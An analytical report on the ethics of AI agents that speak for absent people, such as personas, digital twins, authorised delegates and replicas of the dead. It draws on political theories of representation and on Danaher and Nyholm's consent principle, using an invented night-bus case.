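# Privacy, autonomy and manipulation when AI agents speak for absent people

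## How AI agents come to speak for absent people

A *simulated representative* is an AI agent whose statements someone presents as the views of a person or a group. A political campaign may test a speech on simulated voters, and a chief executive may let a chatbot answer employees in his place. The people being represented are absent, and although some of them sent the agent, others do not know it exists.

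AI agents that speak for absent people raise the hardest problems in *deliberation*, which is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons before making a shared decision. Town halls and citizens' assemblies are formal examples. Informal discussion on social media also influences these decisions, and Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) rates it as far more effective in shaping public opinion. A *stakeholder* is anyone whose interests a decision affects, and in most decisions most stakeholders are absent.

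Bringing absent people into a decision is slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) recounts how patients, advocates and medical experts rewrote the American rules for allocating donated kidneys through repeated public consultation. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but it took twenty years. The political scientist James Fishkin describes the general difficulty as a trilemma: it is hard to include very many people, count them equally and still have them think an issue through. An agent that speaks for an absent stakeholder seems to avoid this problem, because it takes none of that person's time and perhaps none of their attention.

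AI agents usually run on a *language model*, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The *prompt* is the text an operator gives the model to work from. A prompt that opens with "You are a retired fisherman in northern Norway" will usually get a reply in roughly that voice, even though no real fisherman is speaking. Where the prompt leaves something out, the model fills the gap with patterns from its training text. So it matters a great deal how much information about a real person the prompt contains, and whether that person agreed to its use.

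### The night bus

In an invented example, a town council is deciding whether to cut a night bus. Ana cleans offices at night and takes that bus home, but she cannot attend the meeting because it overlaps with her shift. Nobody on the council knows that she could manage without the one o'clock bus, since she is still working then, but that the 4.40 is her only way home and she would rather pay a higher fare than lose it.

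The agents that might speak in Ana's place differ in whether they model a type of person or Ana in particular. Those that model Ana also differ in whether she has authorised them to take part or still could.

A *persona* is an agent that models only a type of person, and its maker invents it from a description. A *twin* models a named living person, and an operator builds it from that person's data to predict what they would say. A *delegate* is an agent that a person has authorised to take part in a deliberation on their behalf. A *replica* simulates a named person who has died or can no longer speak for themselves, so any permission must have been given before that happened.

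Authorisation here means permission for the agent to speak in the discussion, which goes further than permission to record an interview. An agent can therefore change kind while its software stays the same. Ana's twin becomes a delegate when she sends it to the meeting, and her delegate becomes a replica if a stroke leaves her unable to correct it.

Other writers use these terms differently. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) allows a "digital twin" of a typical swing voter, which is a persona by the definitions above. It also reserves "twin" for models that keep exchanging data with the person, and uses "digital shadow" when the data flow only one way. This report calls both twins if they model a named living person without authority to speak for that person.

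### Building a persona or a twin

To create a persona, the operator only has to write a short profile (age, occupation, income, perhaps a political leaning), tell the model to answer as that person and add the question. Novelli and colleagues call the result an "ungrounded persona", because its behaviour reflects the conversational defaults of the training text rather than the observed characteristics of any group of voters. More elaborate versions add a memory to keep the character consistent through a long conversation. The Empty Chair tool, which brings missing stakeholders' perspectives into policy discussions, is also in this category.

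An operator can also make thousands of personas by building a synthetic population. The operator combines census tables, surveys and voter files, then generates artificial residents until their ages, incomes and other attributes match those of the real district. This corrects the mix of personas, but each one is still invented. Novelli and colleagues also point out that a synthetic population can match a city's ages and incomes while leaving out who knows whom.

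In the night-bus case, a council officer types: "Woman in her forties, night-shift cleaner, no car, low income. What would she say about losing the night bus?" The officer gets back a fluent paragraph about safety after dark and respect for essential workers. It may well be broadly right, but it would include the 4.40 only by luck, because the officer never asked Ana anything.

A twin is built from information about the person it represents. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer asked each participant a set list of questions, from their life story to their views on current issues, and improvised follow-up questions. The interviews averaged about two hours and produced transcripts of about 6,500 words each. Participants then completed a long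 social survey and a personality questionnaire, among other tasks.

The most detailed prompt contained a participant's transcript and survey answers, an instruction to imitate that person, and up to four questions. The researchers first removed the survey questions they were about to ask, so that the model could not copy the answers. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which needs no special training for the task. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, adjusting its internal parameters using other participants' answers.

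Park and colleagues identify two ways a twin can get an answer from an interview. The participant may have stated it while discussing another topic, or the model may infer it from something else they said. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For the rest, a twin based only on the interview has little beyond the model's general picture of similar people, which is also all that a persona has. The distinction between twins and personas is therefore less clear in their answers than in their definitions, especially when the twin has little source material. Park and colleagues also tested a version that used only a brief paragraph each participant had written about themselves. They call it a "persona", but this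 report treats it as a poorly informed twin because it models a real individual.

Suppose Ana gave such an interview last year for a study of working life. She talked about her shifts, her bad knee, her sister's debts and the morning the bus never came. The firm that holds the transcript now sells the council answers from an AI agent that speaks as Ana. The agent might well mention the 4.40 bus, or at least work out from her hours which bus she needs. Ana agreed to be interviewed, but she doesn't know that an agent is answering the council in her name.

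### Building a delegate or a replica

A delegate can use the same kind of model and much the same kind of interview, but the person it speaks for commissions it and can correct it. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe one design, which they run as a public web platform. The agent interviews its user and saves what seems worth keeping in a memory, a plain text document that it uses across deliberations. When the agent joins a discussion, it writes a short opinion based on that memory and any interview on the specific topic. The user may ask it to do this or set a timer that lets it join discussions unprompted. The user can edit or withdraw the opinion afterwards, and can edit the memory to change what the agent contributes everywhere.

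Low and colleagues argue that earlier simulations lack this loop, since people whom researchers simulate usually cannot see or correct the output. Workplaces have simpler arrangements. The chief marketing officer of the storage company Wasabi missed a board meeting and "presented" through a video of his AI avatar, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). The video barely counts as a delegate, since it cannot take questions.

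Ana's AI delegate interviews her on her phone during a break. She tells it about the 4.40 bus and the fare. She reads its draft, strikes out a sentence that makes her sound angrier than she is, and sends the delegate to the meeting. A councillor proposes replacing the bus with a minibus that passengers book a day ahead. Ana has never considered the idea, so the delegate has to put together an answer from its memory or pass.

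The maker of a replica cannot interview the person and must work from records. Living people already use this method. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees. Another executive in The Straits Times article used about two million words of his own material. For someone who has died, a relative or a company would gather letters, messages and recordings, transcribe the recordings and place the text in a prompt. If there is too much text to fit, software can store it and fetch the passages closest to each question. The operator then tells the model to answer in that person's manner, and may add a synthetic copy of the voice.

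Allaire can read what his double produces and object. In the replica version of the case, Ana died in the spring. Her daughter makes an agent that addresses the meeting in Ana's voice, using years of voice messages and a letter Ana sent the council when it last threatened the route. The letter is about an older timetable. A model can extend its arguments to the new one, but Ana cannot confirm that they reflect her views.

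### Mediators

AI also enters deliberation in a role that does not stand in for anyone. An AI *mediator* works on what participants themselves have written. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which a team led by Google DeepMind researchers named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist of public reasoning. Tessler and colleagues describe how it runs:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
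2. A language model drafts a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts from each participant's opinion how that participant would rank the drafts.
4. A ranked-choice voting method combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading drafts.
5. Participants rank the drafts they receive and write criticisms of the winner, and the system revises it.

In the original experiments, participants finished by choosing between the first winning statement and the revised one, and each question took about fifteen minutes.

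Step 3 predicts what a named individual would prefer, just as a twin does, and Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed. But prediction alone does not make the system a simulated representative. Participants supply the opinions and can reject the draft, and nobody presents it as the testimony of someone absent. If the council asked a language model to write Ana's opinion instead of having her type it into the Habermas Machine, a persona would take part in her place, though the mediator would run exactly as before.

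### Who can be wronged

The *represented person* is the person or group member whose views the agent claims to voice. In the twin, delegate and replica versions, this is Ana. With a persona, it is every night-shift cleaner in town, including those who disagree with one another. The *operator* is whoever builds or runs the agent and decides where it speaks. This could be the council, a contractor, Ana's daughter, or Ana together with the company behind her app. A *listener* is a human who hears or reads the agent's statements while forming a view.

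An operator can wrong Ana by putting words in her mouth or making her bad knee public, and can wrong the councillor who changes his vote because he believes he has heard from a cleaner. Others with a stake include Ana's sister, whose debts are in the transcript although she never spoke to an interviewer, and another cleaner, who might have come in person if the council had not thought her side was already covered.

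### Use in 2026

Twins are already a business. In July 2026 Simile, a year-old company in Palo Alto, raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*, reports that the company eventually aims to model all eight billion people, and that CVS Health used 400,000 of its twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. According to PYMNTS's *Simile Raises $200 Million for AI Digital Twin Service*, the company developed its initial model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people. This resembles the study by Park and colleagues because three of them co-founded Simile, but participants in that study consented to the use of their data only for academic research. Unless Simile has interviewed far more than 1,000 people, most of the 400,000 twins CVS used must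 be based on other data. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists transaction logs among the reported training material.

Political campaigns mostly use personas. A human focus group typically brings together six to ten recruits for up to two hours. In a simulated one, several agents with different voter profiles talk to each other, and the party can run it again the same afternoon with a different moderator or message. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists preparing for the midterm elections polled pools of simulated voters from the company Aaru and used the MiroFish platform to forecast reactions to events such as an end to the Iran war. Democrats moved more slowly, many of them wary of the privacy risks. In an interview for Karpas' *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology, worries that leaders will take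 their sense of the public from AI and then present it back to the public as reality.

Pollsters call the survey version "silicon sampling". In its *Q&A*, Pew Research Center rules it out for its own polls and says it interviews only real people. Simulated answers have still reached the news. In March 2026, an Axios article cited a figure for how many people trust their doctors and nurses without at first disclosing that it came from an Aaru simulation (New Statesman, 2026).

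## Who has the authority to speak for others

A pollster who surveys simulated voters may care only whether their answers are accurate. But when a simulated cleaner tells a council what cleaners will accept, people can also ask who gave it the right to speak for cleaners. Political philosophers have long asked the same question about members of parliament, charities and self-appointed spokespeople.

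### What it means to represent someone

Hanna Pitkin set the terms of the modern debate in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She wrote that to represent is, at its simplest, to make present again, but that people use the word in several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes these senses. *Authorisation* is how a representative gets the position, such as by election. *Accountability* is the power of the represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, or at least to demand an explanation. Neither guarantees that the representative does the job well. *Resemblance*, which Pitkin called descriptive representation, means sharing the appearance, interests or experiences of the represented. *Acting for* people means advancing their interests. In *symbolic representation*, someone stands for a people much as a flag does.

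A persona at most resembles the people it speaks for. Pitkin thought little of resemblance alone, because it supplies information about people without doing anything on their behalf. She defined representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". She also required that the represented be capable of judgement and not object to what the representative does in their name. Ana has never heard of her twin, so her not objecting to it can hardly meet the condition Pitkin had in mind.

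Anne Phillips gives resemblance more weight, arguing that people from excluded groups need to be present in politics themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four of her reasons: their presence gives others in the group role models, partly makes up for past injustice, brings overlooked interests onto the agenda and encourages people to take part. A persona of a night-shift cleaner could help raise overlooked interests if it prompted a councillor to check the timetable, but the other three benefits depend on a real cleaner having a seat.

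In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) objects that Pitkin treats the represented as already known, with interests that a representative can easily identify. He thinks representatives partly create the groups they speak for by choosing how to describe them. On his account, a *maker* presents a *subject* to an *audience* as standing for an *object*, which is a picture of some real *referent*. In the night-bus case, the council officer is the maker, the persona is the subject, the referent is the cleaners themselves, and the object is a picture of them as people who worry about safety after dark.

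People can dispute how someone who claims to speak for them portrays them, and ask "who are you to tell me what I want?" Saward calls this reading back. In the British election of 2005, the Conservatives portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, but much of the public did not vote as if it was. Saward also warns that a claim to represent people can silence them, by taking over their voice or making their absence seem necessary. Reading back can remedy this only if people get to see how they have been portrayed.

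### The argument from standing

These ideas support an argument against treating most simulated representatives as representatives at all:

1. Anyone who speaks for a person in a decision claims a standing, namely that listeners should count the words as that person's own contribution.
2. That standing requires authorisation beforehand or accountability afterwards.
3. Personas and unauthorised twins have neither.
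4. So their statements are conjecture about what people think, or advocacy on their behalf.

Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, illustrate this standing with a drug company's spokesperson. When she announces that a vaccine was 95% effective in a trial, the company has made the assertion and has to answer for it. Someone can also speak *as* a member of a group, as when a cleaner gives her view of the buses without committing other cleaners to anything. Many personas do not claim even that much. A campaign that tries out a speech on simulated voters does not claim that real voters have agreed to it, so the argument does not apply.

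Problems start when organisers need a whole group to take part but consult only a few people as examples of it. Townsend and Lupin describe consultations under REDD+, a United Nations programme to cut emissions from deforestation, whose safeguards require the full participation of indigenous peoples and local communities. In Uganda, charities sorted people into smallholder farmers, bricklayers, charcoal dealers and timber traders, then invited "representatives" who had no mandate from anyone. In Nigeria, the organisers picked villagers they considered typical. They then treated what these few people said as the community's answer.

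Townsend and Lupin argue that a person speaks for a group only if the group has authorised them, they intend to speak for it, and listeners recognise both. The intention condition may rule out every AI agent, unless it is enough for the person who sends the agent to have the intention. Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks listeners alone can make someone a group's informal representative, by attributing that person's words to the group or inviting them to stand in for it, possibly without the person knowing. Townsend and Lupin reply that this gives listeners too much power and would excuse officials who pick agreeable "representatives" and count their consent as the group's.

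The two sides disagree less than they appear to about whether standing needs authorisation. Salkin explains how someone comes to have influence, which she distinguishes from authorisation. Her test for when listeners *may* treat someone as speaking for a group includes the group's authorisation, as well as the speaker's relevant knowledge and willingness to take on the role. A council can make a persona the spokesperson for the town's cleaners simply by treating it as one, but under Salkin's test it should not.

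Someone authorised to speak for another person may still have to work out what that person wants. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) gives the example of asking her partner to speak for her in a hospital delivery room. The partner has her permission but still has to interpret her wishes, unless she has written out a text to read aloud. Ana's delegate is in this position as soon as a councillor suggests the minibus. It has her permission to speak, but it still has to decide whether to answer or pass.

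Alcoff would also doubt that calling a statement conjecture makes it harmless, because speaking *about* people is hard to separate from speaking *for* them. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote semi-fictional, first-person accounts of Native Canadian women's lives. Nobody questioned her intentions, but in 1988 a group of Native writers asked her to move aside because her books disempowered Native authors, and she agreed. A persona also invents first-person testimony, and a "simulation" label would not have met those writers' complaint.

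But keeping quiet also has drawbacks. Alcoff recalls a prestigious theorist who came to her university to lecture on the politics of postmodernism. He announced that as a white man he could not speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives, and lectured on architecture instead. His listeners, many of them women or people from oppressed groups, were disappointed. A council that refused to consider cleaners because no cleaner had authorised anyone to speak for them would be making a similar mistake. Conjecture and advocacy are both useful, and the quality of an argument about safety after dark doesn't depend on who makes it. But the council cannot record someone else's argument as the cleaners' own contribution.

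### Those who can authorise no one

Children, future generations and animals seem to be counterexamples to the premise that standing to speak for others requires authorisation or accountability. A parent speaks for a two-year-old in hospital without the child's permission, and people do not usually dismiss what the parent says as conjecture.

The parent does answer to others, though. A court can remove a guardian, doctors can challenge one, and the child may grow up and ask for an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several forms of accountability to people other than the represented, including supervision by other organisations, legal penalties and the judgement of peers. The premise still holds if it allows for these by requiring that, where the represented can neither authorise a representative nor hold one to account, someone else can do so on their behalf.

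It is harder to decide who may speak for future generations, because by the time they can judge what people did in their name, it will be too late to remove anyone. Saward notes that several theorists have nevertheless proposed proxies or stewards for them. An AI agent in this role would also have no interviews or letters from future people to draw on, so whatever it says about their views comes from present people's ideas about them.

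A more promising approach is to speak for future people's interests rather than their opinions. In Pitkin's reading, the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke treated interests as objective and "unattached", meaning that they exist apart from anyone's wishes. If interests are like that, a knowledgeable person can represent them without consulting anybody. This works reasonably well for breathable air, but badly for questions on which future people will disagree, such as how much wealth to give up for a lower risk of disaster. An agent that takes a side on such a question is acting as an advocate for that side rather than as a representative of future people, even if it argues well.

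Animals at least exist now and show some of what they want by how they behave. Saward treats a claim to know what animals want as a representative claim like any other. If an ecologist tells a planning meeting where toads cross a road, someone can go and check. An agent that speaks as a toad and says "I cross here every spring" adds no evidence, although it may well hold people's attention better.

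None of these exceptions covers Ana. She is at work, so she is hard to reach during the meeting but still able to give or refuse permission. A replica that speaks for Ana after her death is an intermediate case, because she could have authorised it while she was alive and its operator can still answer to her family or a court.

### Personas for unheard communities

In *AI Agents in Global Governance*, Eduardo Albrecht (2025) argues that international bodies have a "perspective deficit" because they seldom hear from groups such as communities in conflict zones. He proposes that AI personas take part in their place. He suggests using them to assess needs quickly where surveys are slow or dangerous, to help diplomats practice, and to simulate dialogues between members of opposing groups that test a policy before anyone takes it to the communities.

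In his own project, Ask Amina/Ask Abdalla, Albrecht is testing how agents might represent refugees and combatants on the Sudan-Chad border. The system combines 3D avatars with a language model that looks up material in a knowledge base. A separate "anthropologist agent" chooses that material, which is meant to be representative.

The argument from standing doesn't count against most of these uses. A diplomat who practises on Abdalla knows that no combatant has agreed to anything, and an assessment of need is an estimate that should be judged by its accuracy. The simulated dialogues come closest to speaking for people, because a policy that has "passed" with both sides may reach the real communities as settled. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who works at the same United Nations research centre as Albrecht, worries in a piece for Carnegie Council that people would lose their agency in shaping society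 if only digital twins deliberated.

Albrecht recognises the danger and sets conditions. Operators must inform the communities and let them opt out, agents should add to human participation instead of replacing it, and people should own their digital counterparts and be able to adjust them. The opt-out does little to authorise Amina. She is a composite, so a refugee who objects to her has no record to withdraw, and the silence of people who have never heard of her is not evidence of consent. An agent that a refugee owned, corrected and sent to a meeting would have real authority, but it would be that person's delegate rather than a composite like Amina.

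As a middle course, a committee chosen by the refugees themselves could review Amina's source material, approve her for a particular meeting and withdraw her if she got things wrong. She would then have both authorisation and accountability. The premise that personas have neither is true of those an operator invents alone, but operators can remedy this with such a committee.

The best defence of using Amina without the refugees' authorisation is that they may otherwise have no representation at all. Salkin allows that outsiders may sometimes speak for a group, for example when its members cannot be present or when speaking would expose them to serious harm. Both seem likely on that border. But Salkin's reasons support careful advocacy, which the organisers could offer by introducing Amina as researchers' best reconstruction of what refugees might say. They would still owe the refugees a chance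 to be heard. The villagers in Nigeria could have protested that they spoke only for themselves, whereas an operator can instruct a persona to answer for everyone.

### Representation as the same outcome

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define a good representative by results rather than permission. Its participation must lead to an outcome equivalent to the one the person would have brought about.

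They treat a decision as a series of steps. At each step the participants see the state of the discussion and say something, and a mechanism, such as an AI mediator, turns their words into a new state. The final state is the outcome, and each participant gets some payoff from it. One could demand that an agent match the person's probable words at every step. Jarrett and colleagues think this asks too much, since wording that makes no difference to the result does not matter. Checking each step separately can also miss small errors that build up over a discussion. They therefore compare expected payoffs at the end:

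$$\text{Representativity}(\pi^*,\tilde{\pi})=\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the behaviour of the real group, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the behaviour of the same group with agents in one or more seats. The function $f$ gives the likely outcomes $\omega$ when a group goes through the mechanism $\tau$. $Q$ scores an outcome for each participant, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the two sets of expected scores. The maximum is the worst case over the mechanisms and scoring functions under consideration. Despite the name, lower is better, and zero means the agents are equivalent to the people.

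The experiment used records from the research behind the Habermas Machine, covering 2,290 people in the United Kingdom and 1,662 discussions in groups of three to five. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned two language models to write only the participants' critiques of the draft statement, then tested them on 462 people whose writing was not used in training. The agents did best when the prompt included what the participant had written on other questions. They did much worse when the only extra information about the participant was demographic, which suggests that personas based on demographics may represent individuals poorly.

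One participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model generated a shorter statement of the same worry, while the smaller one generated only praise for the draft.

The researchers then had the mediator revise its statements using the agents' critiques, and another model estimated how much each participant would agree with the revisions. Agents without fine-tuning significantly lowered the estimated agreement, while fine-tuned agents changed it little or not at all. Another language model compared the new statements with those based on the real critiques. With one agent in the group, even the weakest model came within 13% of the best possible score. The gap grew to 30% when the whole group consisted of agents, though the larger fine-tuned model did notably better.

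These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably imitate people better. But other models gave all the scores, and Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that only the participants' own endorsement could properly confirm that an agent represents them. They also intend their agents for simulation and do not recommend them as substitutes for human accountability.

The 13% result shows a weakness in the definition. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the small gap to the mediator, which tends to disregard outlying critiques. If the mediator would have ignored a dissenter anyway, an agent can replace her critique with nonsense and still count as a good representative. Suppose the council will cut the night bus whatever anyone says at the meeting. An agent that says something irrelevant gets the same result Ana would have got, so by this definition it represents her perfectly.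 But Ana might have wanted her objection in the minutes, where the next council could find it.

An agent can also have permission and still get the person wrong. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, offer a mathematical model of people who authorise agents and choose how much to tell them. If a person's true position is $\theta$ and the AI's assumption about people in general is $\mu$, the agent's expected position is

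$$\lambda\theta+(1-\lambda)\mu,$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. Say that Ana's willingness to pay a higher fare is 80 out of 100 and the general assumption is 50. If she tells her delegate enough to bring $\lambda$ to one third, it will argue for 60. Full disclosure has an infinite cost in this model, so nobody's $\lambda$ reaches 1. As a result, decisions through agents never fit the group's preferences better overall than decisions its members make in person, although one member may gain at another's expense. Ana's own delegate could therefore misstate her view while the firm's unauthorised twin gets it right.

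### A perfect twin of Ana

Suppose the firm's twin gave the council exactly the answers Ana would have given that evening, but she knew nothing about it. Would the twin represent her?

People insist on choosing and dismissing their representatives because representatives make mistakes and serve themselves. This is the starting point for arguing that a perfect twin would represent Ana. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that constituents have less need to monitor a representative who already wants what they want. A perfect twin would need no monitoring. It would mention the 4.40 and offer the higher fare, and it would have saved the bus if Ana could have done so by speaking for herself. On this argument, anyone who denies that the twin represents her has to explain what she has lost.

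Ana has lost the choice of whether to speak. Secretly filling in a neighbour's ballot would be fraud even if someone could predict the neighbour's vote with certainty and the count came out the same. Speaking in a decision can be similar to voting, because people speak to agree, refuse and make offers. If the twin accepts the minibus, the council cannot hold Ana to the bargain, because she never made one. However accurate the twin is, its accuracy does not give it the standing that Townsend and Lupin describe.

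Predicted permission is a reasonable guide when nobody can ask the person, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. But Ana is awake and has a phone, so someone can ask her. A defender of the twin might argue that a perfect model would also predict whether she wanted to speak, and would keep quiet if she did not. This argument accepts that her permission matters but still replaces it with a prediction.

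The case against is stronger, though the twin does represent Ana in one sense. Thomas Fossen, another theorist in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes representing as *portraying* someone from representing as *acting for* them. A perfect twin portrays Ana perfectly, so the council could learn from it what she needs and keep the bus for that reason, but the council could not record that she took part. If a councillor rang her the next morning to read her the twin's statement and she said she agreed with every word, the statement would be hers from then on, although its wording had not changed.

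## Consent to being simulated

Even if Ana endorses the twin's statement the next morning, the firm will already have taken her interview, built a model from it and sold the model's answers. She might like the statement and still object to any of those steps.

### Four kinds of permission

If an operator wants to simulate someone, that person can give or refuse permission for four things: the use of their data, the creation of a model, each setting in which the model speaks, and each statement it makes in their name. Permission for one does not cover the others.

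Ana gave permission only for the use of her data, and only for a study of working life. *Who are you?* (2026), which describes a twin made from a person's message archive, applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity to such limits. People who send messages under the norms of a private conversation have not agreed to have those messages used where different norms apply. People can also overestimate how much control they have over their data. In *Clones in the Machine*, Brooke (2025) recalls a post that spread across Meta's platforms in September 2024, in which users declared that the company had no permission to use their data or photos. Meta confirmed that the declaration had no legal effect.

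A refusal to be modeled is also hard to enforce. Building the twin in *Who are you?* required no special hardware or model training, only the archive and a personality questionnaire and written self-description that the person being copied supplied. Someone working without permission would lack the last two, but might well have years of messages.

Settings matter because a person can reasonably want a twin to speak in one place and not another. Ana might be happy for the bus company to consult her twin about timetables, but horrified if her employer asked it whether she was thinking of quitting.

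Permission for each statement is the most demanding kind of consent. If Ana had to approve every sentence in advance, her delegate would save her little time. *Who are you?* suggests limiting a twin's authority by adapting "levels of automation", an engineering scale of how much a machine may do without a human. Ana could let her delegate repeat views she has recorded but require it to ask her before responding to anything new, such as the minibus. A looser setting would let it answer freely and send her a report. The platform that Low and colleagues run, with its timer and editable opinions, comes close to this.

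Withdrawing permission also works differently in each case. Ana can ask the firm to delete her transcript and the model, and she can bar the model from future meetings. She can also disown a statement, but that may come too late to change anything if the council has already voted.

### Danaher and Nyholm's principle

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm made the best-known attempt to say when such simulations are acceptable. In a 2024 article, they introduced the minimally viable permissibility principle, which they named by analogy with the "minimum viable product" of business. They wanted a principle that most people could accept whatever their moral theory. Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* builds on their article.

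It covers "digital duplicates", which Danaher and Nyholm define as partial and at least semi-autonomous digital recreations of real people. Twins, delegates and most replicas fit this definition, while personas do not, because they recreate nobody in particular. Creating and using a duplicate is permissible if:

1. the person has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
2. it has at least some minimal positive value;
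3. people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate;
4. someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm;
5. there is no reason to think that the situation calls for the real person's presence.

Ana's twin fails the consent condition completely. Danaher and Nyholm think people must know who is copying them and why. They should be able to try out the duplicate before anyone else does, veto it, and withdraw their consent at any time afterward. A planned change to the duplicate's form or use requires new consent.

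Even if Ana had signed a form that let the firm use her interview "for related products and services", her signature would probably not be enough to count as consent to being simulated. Danaher and Nyholm point out that people often accept software terms without reading them, and they argue that consent to a duplicate should meet a higher standard.

The twin easily passes the *positive value* test, since the council learns about the 4.40 bus. The bar is so low that Danaher and Nyholm would count a duplicate of yourself that you talk to at night because it amuses you. But the value must be one that others can recognise, so a fraudster's profits don't count.

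The officer who bought the digital twin's answers knows they are simulated, but a councillor who finds "Ana, night-shift cleaner" quoted in the briefing papers may not. The firm could fix this by clearly labelling the quote, but the label would not inform Ana that she had been simulated.

*Harm mitigation.* Danaher and Nyholm place the burden of mitigating harm, by default, on whoever has the most control over the duplicate's effects, which here is the firm. It could remove mentions of Ana's bad knee and her sister's debts from the source material and refuse to sell access to her employer. Danaher and Nyholm suspect that this condition is the hardest to meet in practice, because digital objects are easy to copy and hard to destroy. If the firm gives the council a copy of the twin, the firm can no longer promise Ana that deleting the original will leave no copies.

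Some conversations require the actual person. Danaher and Nyholm imagine someone who is too busy to talk to their spouse in the evenings and sends a duplicate instead. The spouse wants this particular person to listen, so the duplicate is no substitute, however well it talks. Ana's twin can stand in for her if the council only needs facts about shift patterns, but not if the council wants residents to agree to a new service.

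The firm's twin fails at least one of Danaher and Nyholm's five conditions, but that doesn't show that the firm acted wrongly. Danaher and Nyholm offer the conditions as *sufficient* for permissibility and do not claim that they are *necessary*, so their principle leaves open whether a duplicate that fails one is permissible. They say explicitly that some contexts may justify relaxing a condition. They also allow a reading by degrees, on which a duplicate becomes less permissible the more conditions it fails and the more badly it fails them.

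So condemning the firm requires another premise, such as that it is wrong to simulate people in a public decision without their permission when someone could easily have asked them. This premise is plausible, and it follows naturally from Danaher and Nyholm's reason for requiring consent, which is people's interest in controlling copies of themselves. It would condemn the firm, which could have phoned Ana, but not everyone who simulates a person they cannot reach.

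Meeting all five conditions also doesn't by itself make a duplicate a good idea. Danaher and Nyholm's example is DigiDan, a language model that researchers trained to write like the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett agreed to it, though he wanted to outlaw "counterfeit people". Danaher and Nyholm think that DigiDan meets their conditions and that making it was probably advisable, but they treat these as separate judgements.

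### Private use

A consent requirement seems to forbid some harmless things. People may pin a picture of their boss to the bedroom door and throw darts at it, so arguably they should also be allowed to make a duplicate of the boss for the same purpose.

Danaher and Nyholm reply that the duplicate will be difficult to keep private. They also see a difference in kind between a picture and an attempt to recreate how someone thinks and talks, which at the least requires gathering much more personal data. This is a good reply for most duplicates people would actually make, but it is weaker against a model that runs offline on one person's laptop and is based on a description its maker typed from memory. Such a model might never leak, and it contains nothing its maker didn't already know.

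*“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* argues for a right that doesn't depend on a leak of private information. The title comes from an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which a crew member secretly spends time with simulations of his colleagues. Surveillance reveals facts about a person and profiling lets others infer more, but a simulation gives its user what the essay calls "relational access", meaning encounters with a responsive stand-in for a particular person, who takes no part in them. The essay bases the right on people's autonomy and authority, so they would not have to prove harm or claim to own their identity.

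This explains why the colleagues might feel wronged even if nobody told anyone. But the right may be too broad. Someone who rehearses asking for a pay rise in front of a mirror and imagines the boss's replies also has a one-sided encounter with a stand-in. It seems odd that rehearsing with a chatbot instead should require the boss's permission. The case for the right is stronger when the encounters change how the user later treats the real person. A councillor could practise on Ana's twin to find out which arguments make it give up the 4.40, then use them on Ana without her knowing about the practice.

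Ethical objections to simulating someone don't always justify a law. Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and beyond* treats "ex-bots", duplicates of a former partner that the philosopher Paula Sweeney has written about, as a grey area in which legal intervention may be impossible or inappropriate.

### Replicas of the dead

Danaher and Nyholm's basic rule for duplicating the dead is to get permission while the person is alive. If nobody did, they suggest considering how long ago the person died, because people plausibly keep some interest in what happens to their identity after death, and this interest probably weakens with time. As a rough guide, they point to copyright, which commonly lasts for about 70 years after the author's death. After a similar period, anyone may duplicate the person, and there may be earlier exceptions, such as for research on a well-known politician.

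Danaher and Nyholm also consider a duplicate of John Stuart Mill that argues for tyranny and the subjection of women, both of which he opposed. Mill died in 1873, so the waiting period is long over. They think making this duplicate would be insensitive and that a good person would avoid it, but that it is probably not strictly wrong. That seems right for a philosophy class in which everyone knows what Mill wrote, but more doubtful for a public debate, where some listeners will believe Mill held these views.

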